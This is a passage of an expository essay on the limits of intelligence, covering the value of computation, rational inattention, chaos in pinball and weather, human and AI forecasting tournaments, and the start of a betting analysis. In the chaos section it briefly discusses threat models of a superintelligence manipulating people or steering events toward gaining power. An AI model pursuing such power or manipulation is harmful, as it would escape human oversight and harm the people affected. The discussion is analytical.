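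Suppose that each offer is equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and that waiting for an offer costs $1,250. The seller does best by accepting the first offer of at least $15,000. This takes two offers on average and brings an average price of $17,500, which leaves $15,000 after the cost of waiting. If waiting for an offer costs only $200, the best threshold is $18,000. In both cases, the seller should keep waiting as long as the expected improvement from another offer exceeds the cost of waiting for it.

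### When to stop thinking

The same reasoning applies to thought. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation as the improvement it can be expected to make to a decision, minus its cost. For an agent that can do just one more computation $c$ before acting, this is

$$\text{VOC}(c)=E\Big[\max_a \mu_a'\Big]-\max_a \mu_a-\text{cost}(c),$$

where $\mu_a$ is the agent's present estimate of how good action $a$ is and $\mu_a'$ is its estimate after the computation. Apart from the cost, this is Howard's formula for the value of information, with a calculation in place of a survey. The full definition also counts the computations that might follow, and the rule in *Learning to select computations* (2017) is to stop when no computation has positive value.

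Suppose an agent has a familiar plan that works half the time and a new plan whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Success is worth 1. The agent can simulate the new plan using what it already knows, and each simulation has the same chance of success as the real plan.

At the start both plans are worth 0.5. If a simulation succeeds, the estimate for the new plan rises to 2/3 and the agent prefers it. If the simulation fails, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the agent keeps the familiar plan. These results are equally likely, so after one simulation the agent expects ½ × 2/3 + ½ × ½ = 0.583, a gain of 0.083. The agent should therefore act at once if running a simulation reduces the payoff by 0.1, and think first if it reduces the payoff by 0.01.

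Now suppose that each simulation lowers the agent's utility by 0.01, and that the first one succeeded. A second can't change the agent's choice, because even a failure would only make the two plans look equally good, so its value by the one-step formula is −0.01. But two failures in a row would change the choice. If the agent runs a second simulation, and a third only if the second fails, the simulations lower its utility by 0.013 on average and the chance to switch plans raises it by 0.017, so it should continue. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, prove that an agent using the one-step formula may stop too early but never too late.

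They also prove that in problems like this one, the best agent never runs more than $\frac{1}{4c}-3$ simulations, where $c$ is the cost of each. The limit is 22 simulations at a cost of 0.01 and 247 at a cost of 0.001. More generally, the best agent's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Here, knowing the new plan's true success rate would be worth 0.125, so at a cost of 0.01 the agent should run no more than 12.5 simulations on average.

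The limit of 22 doesn't apply to every problem. If the agent knows that the new plan's success rate is either one third or two thirds, then after an equal number of successes and failures its beliefs are the same as when it started, so if thinking was worthwhile then, it still is. An agent can therefore make the right choice at every step and still use more resources on a decision than the decision was worth.

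The reward an agent gives up by spending time thinking also varies between agents. One version of the formula in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) accounts for this by multiplying the expected thinking time by the reward the agent could otherwise earn per unit of time. A busy surgeon could therefore be right to spend much less time on a chess problem than a retired surgeon would.

Working out which computations are worthwhile takes computation too. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) points out that an agent which subtracts a penalty for thinking from the value of each plan has a harder problem to solve, and that solving it takes further computation. Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by asking which program would do best on a given machine in a given environment. The designer can work this out once, and the agent only has to run the program. Their definition also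 helps to separate intelligence from computing power. The machine limits how well any program can do, and an agent's intelligence is how close its program comes to that limit.

### When attention is scarce

Sometimes the costly step is taking the information in. The economist Christopher Sims modeled this in work on what he called rational inattention. The agent can learn as much as it likes about the state of the world, but it pays for each bit it processes. It chooses what to notice, and what to do about it, so as to maximize

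$$V-\kappa\,I(S;D),$$

where $V$ is its expected result, $\kappa$ is the cost per bit, and $I(S;D)$ is the mutual information between the state of the world and what the agent notices.

Take the four-plot oil field again, and give the agent one drill and a complete survey in a thick report. If the agent reads in the best possible way, it picks the right plot with probability

$$\frac{2^{100/\kappa}}{2^{100/\kappa}+3}.$$

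If the agent loses 10 from its payoff for each bit of information it takes in, it is right 99.7 percent of the time. If it loses 36 per bit, it skims the report, takes in about 0.64 bits and is right about 70 percent of the time. Its net payoff is then about 27, compared with 8 for reading everything and 5 for ignoring the report.

To an onlooker, the skimming agent looks just like an agent whose survey is right only 70 percent of the time. A clear summary would help the skimming agent more than a better survey, because its survey is already perfect. Raising the stakes would show which problem an agent has. If the oil were worth 200, the skimming agent would read more carefully and be right 94 percent of the time, while the agent with the poor survey would still be right only 70 percent.

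Bits are a poor measure of how much work other kinds of thinking take. A 600-digit number takes about 2,000 bits to read. If it is the product of two large primes, those bits determine both primes, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computing. Sims's model therefore describes limits on taking in information better than it describes limits on computation.

### Do the returns to thinking diminish?

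Suppose an agent thinks by making up plans at random and keeping the best. If the plans' quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 is about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 is only about 3.2 above. The last column of the table is for an agent whose errors in judging plans are as large as the real differences between them.

| Plans compared | Quality of the chosen plan, perfect judgment | Quality of the chosen plan, poor judgment |
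|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

The expected quality of the best plan can't grow faster than this. Let $M$ be the quality of the best of $n$ plans, in standard deviations above average. For any positive $t$, $e^{tE[M]}$ is at most the average of $e^{tM}$, which is at most the sum of the averages for the separate plans, $n e^{t^2/2}$. Taking logarithms and choosing the $t$ that gives the tightest bound yields $E[M]\le\sqrt{2\ln n}$. To double this bound, the agent has to consider $n^4$ plans instead of $n$.

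The result depends on the normal distribution. If a few plans are hundreds of times better than the rest, as may be true of business ideas, the best of $n$ plans can improve much faster as $n$ grows, but the agent must be able to recognize the best plan to benefit. Recognizing a good answer is easier in mathematics because a computer can check a proof. Leech and colleagues note that 42 percent of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

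Diminishing returns to more plans also don't imply diminishing returns to intelligence, because intelligence improves the plans themselves, while the number of plans depends largely on computing time. An agent whose average plan is one standard deviation better gets as much from 10 plans as the original agent gets from 100, and more from 100 than the original agent gets from 1,000.

Reasoning can do much better than random search by breaking a problem into parts. Suppose a plan has ten independent parts, and its quality is the sum of theirs. The agent drafts ten versions of each part and keeps the best, so it judges 100 drafts. The finished plan is about 4.9 standard deviations better than a random one, which is as good as the best of a million complete plans. Similarly, an agent needs about $2^{49}$ guesses on average to find a 50-bit password that it can test only as a whole, but at most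 50 if it can test each bit separately.

Partial results are also reusable. Once somebody has proved a lemma, everybody can use it without proving it again. Four other papers in OpenAI's October release cite the result on the zeta function. Another proves that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions, and its proof relies on two more new results from the release. A random search would have to find such a proof all at once.

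Solving a problem in parts doesn't work when the parts only have value together, or when the agent can't tell whether a part is good until the whole is finished. Combining old results also creates a search problem. Twenty known methods form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so the agent needs some sense of which combinations are promising. In research that needs experiments, it may also have to wait for experimental results on each part.

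### Three frames of a falling apple

Proofs need no data, but most goals depend on facts that an agent has to infer from limited observations. Yudkowsky believes that people use such observations very badly. His 2008 story *That Alien Message* is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 by present standards. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern that delivers one bit per second, or about four million bits in a month and a half. People work out that the bits are a picture of a five-dimensional space. When a second picture arrives ten years later, they begin to infer the physics of the senders' universe, and eventually they outwit the senders.

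The story is an illustration, not evidence, but Yudkowsky uses it to claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that one bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. That limit is very generous, since twenty bits could pick out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones.

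Data reach this limit only if they bear on the question. Near the Earth's surface, Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect, so three frames can't favor Einstein's theory. A better thinker could still come up with the theory. Yudkowsky's standard of perfection is Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis a computer could calculate and gives simpler ones more weight. It would take infinite computing power.

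*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Benthall argues against the idea that an AI could rapidly make itself far more intelligent by rewriting its own program. He treats prediction as updating by Bayes' rule and lists four ways to improve it. An agent can calculate more accurately only until its calculations are exact, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't use intelligence to improve its prior, because the prior is whatever it believed before seeing any data. The fourth way, getting better data, is the only one without a known bound, and it requires the agent to interact with the world.

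The argument shows that there is a ceiling, but not how far below it any agent is. Its treatment of the prior is also too strict for real agents, which haven't thought of every hypothesis. Thinking of a new one can improve an agent's predictions even without new data. Bernhard Riemann, for example, worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein used it in general relativity.

In posts from March 2026, quoted by the economist Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, conjectures that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares raising the ratio to making a ball rounder, and at some point the ball is so round that further work hardly matters. He thinks smart people are close to the bound but not quite at it.

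### The floor under an estimate

Statistics can settle part of this dispute, because it gives the smallest error that any method could achieve with the same data. For $n$ independent observations, the Cramér–Rao bound is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{n\,J(\theta)},$$

where $\hat\theta$ is any estimate that is right on average and $J(\theta)$ measures how much one observation reveals about the unknown quantity $\theta$. Somebody who tosses a biased coin 100 times and reports the share of heads has a typical error of up to 5 percentage points. No cleverer method that is right on average for every possible bias can do better. With 10,000 tosses the error falls to at most half a point.

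Even a fairly crude method can come close to the smallest error the data allow, and in such cases Benthall and Chollet are right. With normally distributed measurements, the median of about 157 is as accurate as the mean of 100. Switching from the median to the mean, which is the best method here, reduces the error by about 20 percent, less than doubling the data would.

The apple is different. Suppose three frames show it 0, 1 and 4 units below its starting point, with a typical measurement error of 0.1. An agent that assumes constant speed predicts 7 for the next frame, while one that assumes constant acceleration predicts 9, which is correct apart from a typical error of about 0.44. The better idea removes an error of 2 units without any new data, as Yudkowsky would expect. Further thought about the same frames doesn't help. An agent that already knew the strength of gravity could reduce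 the error to about 0.15, but that knowledge would come from earlier observations.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the general formula behind this contrast:

$$\text{expected squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\text{irreducible noise}.$$

Bias comes from using the wrong kind of model, as when an agent assumes that the apple falls at a constant speed. Variance comes from fitting the model to a limited sample. Better thinking can remove a lot of bias and some variance, and more data reduces the variance further. Neither reduces the noise, though measuring something new may show that part of it was predictable. In chaotic systems such as the weather, tiny measurement errors grow quickly, so even an agent with the right model can make accurate predictions only a short time ahead.

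Yudkowsky is therefore most likely to be right where the data are rich and follow a simple law that nobody has thought of yet. Benthall and Chollet are most likely to be right where people already have a good model and the remaining error is mostly noise. Mathematics has no statistical floor, and the results of 2026 show that people were far from the limit of what they could get from known facts. This counts against a broad reading of Chollet's conjecture, but not necessarily against the conjecture itself, because the AI models had trained on far more mathematics than any person could read and worked much faster, so they may have succeeded without a better conversion ratio.

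### Near the optimum

Chollet agrees that machines are faster and have unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but thinks people can get most of these benefits from external tools. Smith replies that machines could still transform the economy even if Chollet is right about the optimum. People can run more copies of an AI by building another data center, whereas the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. A machine can also take in far more data at once than a person. Smith imagines a refinery for rare earth metals that records everything its workers and equipment do, so that an AI can find many small improvements. In Sims's terms, such a machine needs much less effort to process each bit of information.

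Smith also doubts that people with tools can match this by working in groups. Each member has to notice a pattern and then put it into words for the others, so a pattern too diffuse for one person to grasp may escape the whole group. He calls patterns this diffuse "cloud laws". His best example is language, which AI models learned to produce after linguists had spent decades looking for simple rules. Economies and turbulent air might also follow cloud laws, but this is a guess, and some of these systems may turn out to be mostly noise.

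Copies and memory are resources in the sense used for the oil field, so Smith's reply is compatible with a strict limit on intelligence. How much copies help depends on the task. If a thousand copies each write one plan for the same problem, they gain only the 3.2 standard deviations in the table, unless they can divide the problem into parts. If they work on a thousand separate problems, they get a thousand times as much done as one copy in the same time.

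## How much of the future can be predicted, and what makes forecasts better?

An agent cannot use better reasoning or more copies of itself to predict an outcome that depends on details nobody can measure. The more an outcome depends on such details, the less a forecaster can gain from intelligence. This irreducible uncertainty is hard to measure in politics or business, but we can calculate it for a pinball machine with simple geometry.

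### Twelve bounces

Jeffrey Heninger did this calculation for the research group AI Impacts. The player launches a ball among three round disks at the top of a flat, frictionless board and wants it to bounce between them for as long as possible. The disks have a radius $R$ of 2 cm, and the gap $L$ between any two of them is at least 5 cm.

Imagine two balls moving side by side at the same velocity, a tiny distance $db_0$ apart. They hit the curved edge of a disk at angles that differ by $d\theta=db_0/(R\cos\theta)$. A bounce turns a ball by twice the angle at which it hits, so the two paths now spread apart at an angle of $2\,d\theta$. When the balls reach the next disk, the distance between them is at least

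$$db_1 = 2L\,d\theta=\frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db_0\;\ge\;\frac{2L}{R}\,db_0=5\,db_0.$$

An error in the starting position therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If two balls start an atom's width apart, about $10^{-10}$ meters, they will be at least 2.4 cm apart after 12 bounces, so one could hit a disk in the center while the other misses it. Aiming more carefully than this wouldn't help much, because quantum mechanics makes a ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain.

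| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error exceeds the disk's radius |
|---|---|
| 1 millimeter | 2 |
| 1 micrometer | 7 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |

Predicting one more bounce of the ball takes five times more precision about its starting position, so a player who becomes a thousand times more precise can predict only four or five more bounces. Intelligence hardly matters, since anyone who knew the starting position exactly could trace the ball's path with a ruler and a compass.

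Weather is a chaotic system, and Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, note that after about 10 days, simulations of it do worse than guessing from historical averages. They conclude that even an agent with unlimited cognitive ability would face low ceilings on some skills, and that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence could not beat them. In chess it could do much better than people, as computers already do. Pinball is chaotic, so neither people nor a superintelligence could plan more than a few bounces ahead.

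Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next June, but the average rainfall for June is easy to estimate. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed, although in some chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

They also suggest that chaos in the brain could make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, so even a perfect copy of a brain might soon stop matching the original. But they leave open whether this happens in the brain as a whole, and the argument only rules out manipulation that relies on exact prediction, whereas a con artist can deceive someone without knowing what each of their neurons will do.

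### Steering instead of predicting

Good pinball players do well by keeping the ball away from the chaotic part of the board, rather than by trying to predict twelve bounces. AI Impacts describes how professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers.

Critics of the argument from chaos make the same point about agents in general. An agent wants to bring about an outcome, and prediction is only one way to do that. The agent can also avoid a chaotic system, as the pinball professionals do, or dampen the chaos. For example, a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) swings chaotically, but shaking its support fast enough can hold it upright.

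A third option is to steer. Suppose a player can see the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimeter and can nudge it after every bounce. The error grows to half a millimeter by the next bounce, when the player corrects it. The ball can keep bouncing indefinitely, even though the measurement error is a million times the width of an atom. Small nudges are enough because the system magnifies them just as it magnifies errors.

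Steering, however, needs a steady supply of information. Because the error grows fivefold per bounce, the player must take in at least $\log_2 5$ (about 2.3) bits per bounce, the kind of limit that Touchette and Lloyd's work on control would suggest. If the player looks away, the ball is out of control within four bounces. The player also needs a way to nudge the ball. AI Impacts makes a similar point about weather, which people can influence by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust what they do every day. An agent doing this would need aircraft, instruments and permission to fly.

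Chaos therefore rules out some plans, such as one in which an AI makes a single remark to a stranger and foresees the long chain of events that ends with it in power. An agent that can keep watching and intervening faces a much weaker limit, which depends more on its information and resources than on its intelligence.

The critics also object that the argument from chaos would rule out things people have already done, such as landing on the Moon. Chaos would keep a superintelligence close to human performance only if people had already found most of the regularities in the world, and chaos theory does not imply that they have. People's forecasts are better evidence of how close they are to the limit of what can be predicted.

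### What makes some people better forecasters

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. One question in September 2011 was whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of that year, which it did not.

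The tournament used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. Somebody who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

The project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) describes the main ones. Some volunteers took a probability tutorial that taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several predictions, and watch for overconfidence. Others worked in teams whose members could debate one another's forecasts. At the end of each year, the project named the most accurate 2 percent "superforecasters" and let them work together the following year.

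According to *Superforecasting*, a 2015 book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, the tutorial took about an hour and improved accuracy by roughly 10 percent over the following year. Teams were 23 percent more accurate than people working alone. Superforecasters did much better still, but they were not randomly assigned, so their results combine talent, motivation and the benefit of working with other good forecasters.

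The book also reports that the ordinary volunteers scored higher on intelligence tests than about 70 percent of the population, and the superforecasters higher than about 80 percent. The best predictor of who became a superforecaster was commitment to updating beliefs and improving, which was roughly three times as powerful as intelligence. However, nearly everyone in the project was fairly intelligent, so differences in intelligence could not explain much. The results show what separates good forecasters from other able volunteers, but they can't show how much better a far more intelligent forecaster would do.

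### Bias, noise and missing information

A forecast can be wrong because the forecaster lacks information, is biased in one direction or makes random errors. Satopää and colleagues introduce their method for separating these causes with an example in which forecasters estimate the probability that a fair coin tossed twice lands heads both times.

| Forecaster | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Knows nothing and says 25 percent | 0.188 |
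| Knows the first toss and says 0 or 50 percent | 0.125 |
| Knows the first toss but thinks the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time | 0.130 |
| Knows the first toss but mistakes an unrelated toss for the second | 0.250 |

The third forecaster is biased and the fourth is noisy. The fourth knows as much as the second but does twice as badly, and would do better by ignoring both tosses and saying 25 percent. A forecaster who reacts to irrelevant news can therefore do worse than one who knows nothing.

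Their full model imagines that all the evidence for and against an event adds up to a single number $Z^*$, and that the event happens if the number is positive. Each forecaster has a personal reading $Z$ of that number. Then

$$\text{bias}=E[Z]-E[Z^*],\quad \text{information}=\operatorname{Cov}(Z,Z^*),\quad \text{noise}=\operatorname{Var}(Z)-\operatorname{Cov}(Z,Z^*).$$

The model measures information on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the forecaster has all the evidence. It needs forecasts of many events, because a single wrong forecast could come from bias, noise or missing information. It also assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise, since otherwise they would correct for them.

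To test the method, Satopää and colleagues simulated forecasters who resembled the project's untrained volunteers. Events that changed the status quo happened 21 percent of the time. The forecasters had a bias of 0.5 towards expecting change, information of 0.2 and noise of 1. The model's formula gives the following scores for these forecasters and for improved versions of them:

| Simulated forecaster | Expected Brier score |
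|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.274 |
| Untrained, with perfect information | 0.274 |
| Untrained, without the bias | 0.222 |
| Untrained, without the noise | 0.179 |
| Untrained, with neither bias nor noise | 0.148 |
| Always says 21 percent | 0.166 |

Perfect information alone has no value in this model. A forecaster with all the evidence becomes certain about every event, but bias and noise still make the forecast wrong 27 percent of the time. Without bias or noise, the same information would lower the score from 0.148 to 0. Information and the ability to use it are therefore strong complements, as the survey data and the skill to read them were for the prospector. The result is this extreme because the model's forecasters never account for their own noise. A real person who had often been wrong would probably become less certain.

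How much fixing noise, bias or missing information reduces the error again depends on the order in which they are fixed. Satopää and colleagues therefore average each problem's contribution over all six possible orders. For the simulated volunteer, this attributes 47 percent of the error to noise, 33 percent to bias and 20 percent to missing information.

In the real data, they found that noise reduction contributed most to the success of training, teamwork and selecting superforecasters. The result for training surprised them because training was partly meant to reduce bias. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a blog summary of the paper, adds that training reduced noise a little and teamwork reduced it a lot. Teams also had better information about near-term events and less bias about more distant ones.

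Much of this noise is easy to remove by averaging many people's forecasts, because random errors tend to cancel out. In a later paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues find that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast, also reduce bias and make better use of information.

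Information could still have been important, despite these findings. Training can't reveal a government's secret plans, so it could hardly have worked by supplying them. In the model, a forecaster who read a crucial report and ignored it is classed as lacking information, just like one who never saw it, so some of the missing information is actually a failure of reasoning.

### Did secret information help?

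The intelligence agencies had their own forecasting market, where analysts with access to classified material answered many of the same questions. In 2013 the columnist David Ignatius reported in the *Washington Post* that superforecasters had done about 30 percent better than these analysts. The figure became famous because it implied that careful amateurs could beat professionals who had classified material, just by reading the news.

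In 2022, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin looked for the evidence behind the claim and found that it came from comparing the price on the analysts' market with forecasts combined by the Good Judgment Project's best algorithm. The algorithm gave more weight to people with good records and made the combined forecast more extreme, while the analysts' market seems to have had little trading. When Leech and Yagudin compared the two prediction markets, the project's did about as well as the analysts'.

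This makes the amateurs look less exceptional, but if secret information had been a large advantage, the analysts' market should still have been clearly ahead. The analysts may not have tried as hard, since forecasting on the market was not their main job. The questions also had to be ones that public sources could settle afterwards, and newspapers usually cover such events well in advance. Secret information is probably worth much more for questions such as where a submarine is.

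### A better model or more news?

Researchers can change an AI forecaster's model without changing its access to news, or the reverse. This is hard to do with people, who can't easily be made more intelligent or made to forget the news.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, did both. They wrote 287 questions about events that were still undecided on July 1, 2026, then tested eight AI models after the results were known. The models could use only material published before that date. The table reports scores on the Brier Index, $100(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}})$, where always answering 50 percent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

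| Model | No search | News archive and web search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 58.4 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 58.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 57.6 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 2.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 57.2 | 5.8 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 56.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.7 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.3 | 51.8 | 1.5 |

News search helped every model, but the weakest model with search still did worse than six of the others without it. Replacing the weakest model with GPT-6 Astra added 4.0 points without search and 6.6 points with it. Using the better model and search together added 8.1 points, more than the 5.5-point sum of their separate gains, so each helped more with the other.

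This pattern is less clear across all eight models. A model's accuracy without search was a poor predictor of how much it gained from searching, and the number of pages it read was a much better one. Kimi K3 was one of the two models that read the most, and it gained the most. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, but it read less than one page per question. Some of the differences in the last column may therefore reflect how much effort a model put into searching rather than how well it reasoned.

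Comparing different models doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence, because each model also learned different facts in training. In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus entered eight pairs of AI forecasters in a tournament. Both forecasters in a pair used the same model and instructions, but one did more reasoning before it answered. The one that reasoned more scored higher in all eight pairs. If extra reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, but the pairs were not fully independent because they answered the same questions. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 with more reasoning and 4.6 with less, on a scale where zero is the average of the forecasters in the comparison.

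In the same tournament, Metaculus tested one older model, DeepSeek-R1, with eleven search arrangements, including no search. None was clearly better than the rest. The margins of error were wide, so this doesn't contradict the benefits Wang and colleagues found, but it suggests that a weaker model may not benefit much from a better search engine. In a summary of its past analyses, Metaculus' *FutureEval* advises developers to use a current frontier reasoning model, because the choice of model made the most difference.

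Information had larger effects in other tests. In *WorldReasoner* (2026), models without search chose the right answer 58.7 percent of the time. Asking them to simulate the event's causes first didn't help (56.6 percent). Search raised accuracy to 68.8 percent, and forecasting shortly before the result was known raised it to 74.7 percent. Waiting is often the most effective way to improve a forecast, but an agent that waits too long may be unable to act on it.

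People also get better information as an event approaches. *TimeSeek* (Shastri, Mostafa and Lee) compared ten models' forecasts with prices on 150 prediction markets at five points in each market's life. One day after a market opened, the best model's squared error was about 17 percent smaller than the market's. One day before it closed, every model's error was at least 70 percent larger than the market's. Search improved every model's forecasts overall, but made them worse in 12 percent of the combinations of model and date.

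More news doesn't improve a forecast if the news is wrong or the model misreads it. Wang and colleagues count 41 questions on which search turned a bad average forecast into a good one, and 11 on which it did the opposite. On another 76, the models did worse than a coin toss with or without search. In one case, every published estimate of a film's opening weekend was too high, so reading more of them only repeated the mistake. In another, the models gave more weight to a specific rumor on social media than to a more recent official statement. They also applied a correct fact about one coin's production to a different coin. Better reasoning could have prevented the last two errors, but probably not the first.

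### AI against the best human forecasters

Until 2025, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score in each season so far. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bots gave to what happened to the probability the professionals gave to it.

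| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the professionals typically gave the actual result a probability about 22 percent higher than the bots did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3 percent, far too small to distinguish from luck. The four best individual forecasters that season were still human. Choosing good bots mattered more than having many, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

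The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above them on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which often concern unusual events. In preliminary results, 17 AI systems ranked above them on questions about economic and other data series, where looking up past values helps a great deal.

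Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024. The company grew out of the tournament project and sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is a good one. The institute has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on questions they never saw, and it accepts that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in fall 2026.

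Metaculus avoids this problem because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In its spring tournament, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots answered during the last hour and a half, possibly with more recent news. AI did roughly as well as the best people in both comparisons, which is significant because the comparisons have different weaknesses.

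On August 20, 2026, a bot led the open Metaculus Cup, and AI systems held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasting systems.

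### Are people already close to the limit?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly people working in teams with simple automated tools. They argued that forecasts of such events have a high "irreducible error" and that people are already close to that limit. In chess, by contrast, people are limited by their own abilities rather than by chance.

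The prediction has held up so far. The best AI systems have caught up with trained teams, but no comparison shows them clearly ahead. The small change between the last two Metaculus seasons also fits with both teams approaching the same ceiling. In Wang and colleagues' test, search improved geopolitical forecasts only a little on average and sometimes made them worse. The researchers suggest that the news on such questions is largely commentary and competing predictions.

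But two forecasters can be level without being close to the limit. Suppose that one gives an event probability $a$, the other gives it probability $b$, and the result $y$ is 0 or 1. The squared error of their average is

$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-y\right)^2=\frac{(a-y)^2+(b-y)^2}{2}-\frac{(a-b)^2}{4}.$$

If the professionals and the bots are equally accurate but disagree, the average of their forecasts is more accurate than either, so neither can have reached the limit of what can be predicted. If their forecasts typically differed by 20 percentage points, averaging them would lower the Brier score by 0.01. In the spring tournament, the professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The two teams must therefore have disagreed on many questions, and each could probably have improved its forecasts by using the other's. This is evidence against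 the idea that people have reached the limit, although the remaining room for improvement might be small.

Forecasts of AI progress suggest that the correctable part of forecasting error is sometimes large. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that leading human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem in 2026 at 5 percent. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. One surprise could be bad luck, but Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Repeated errors in the same direction are a bias that a better forecaster could correct, rather than irreducible uncertainty.

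Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right that a superintelligence would not predict elections as reliably as a chess program beats a grandmaster. Their stronger claim, that trained people are already near the limit, has less support. Metaculus's questions usually resolve within months and cover subjects from gasoline prices to court cases, so equal scores on them don't settle whether the claim holds for geopolitics. A direct test would have current AI systems and trained human teams forecast many geopolitical questions at the same time.

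An AI system could also be more useful than a human team without being more accurate. Alexander estimates that hiring superforecasters to study a question costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Someone with an AI forecaster can ask thousands of questions and repeat them every day. Whether anyone can get rich from these forecasts depends partly on what other traders know.

To choose between actions, an agent needs to know what each would cause. A government considering a vaccine mandate, for example, wants to compare deaths with and without it. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Even a correct answer can mislead an agent about causes. If a bad economy helps an opposition party win an election and then continues, the party's victory would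 predict a bad economy without causing it.

Causal forecasts are hard to check because real events happen only once. The institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe what happens. This directly measures the decision's effect, though only in a world much simpler than the real one.

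## Why does knowing more than the market not always make a trader rich?

A trader who forecasts prices better than the market may still not get rich if they bet the wrong amount, can't find anyone to take the other side, or run out of money before the price moves. The effect of skill is easiest to see in a game with a biased coin, where every player has the same information and starting money.

### How much to bet on a good coin

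Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and a player who bets a dollar on heads either wins or loses a dollar. Betting everything on every toss gives the highest average winnings, but the first tails leaves the player with nothing. If the player instead bets a fraction $f$ of current wealth each time, starting wealth $W_0$ becomes

$$W_n=W_0(1+f)^h(1-f)^{n-h}$$

after $n$ tosses with $h$ heads. In a long game, the share of heads approaches the probability of heads, $p$, so the number of times wealth doubles per toss approaches

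$$g(f)=p\log_2(1+f)+(1-p)\log_2(1-f).$$

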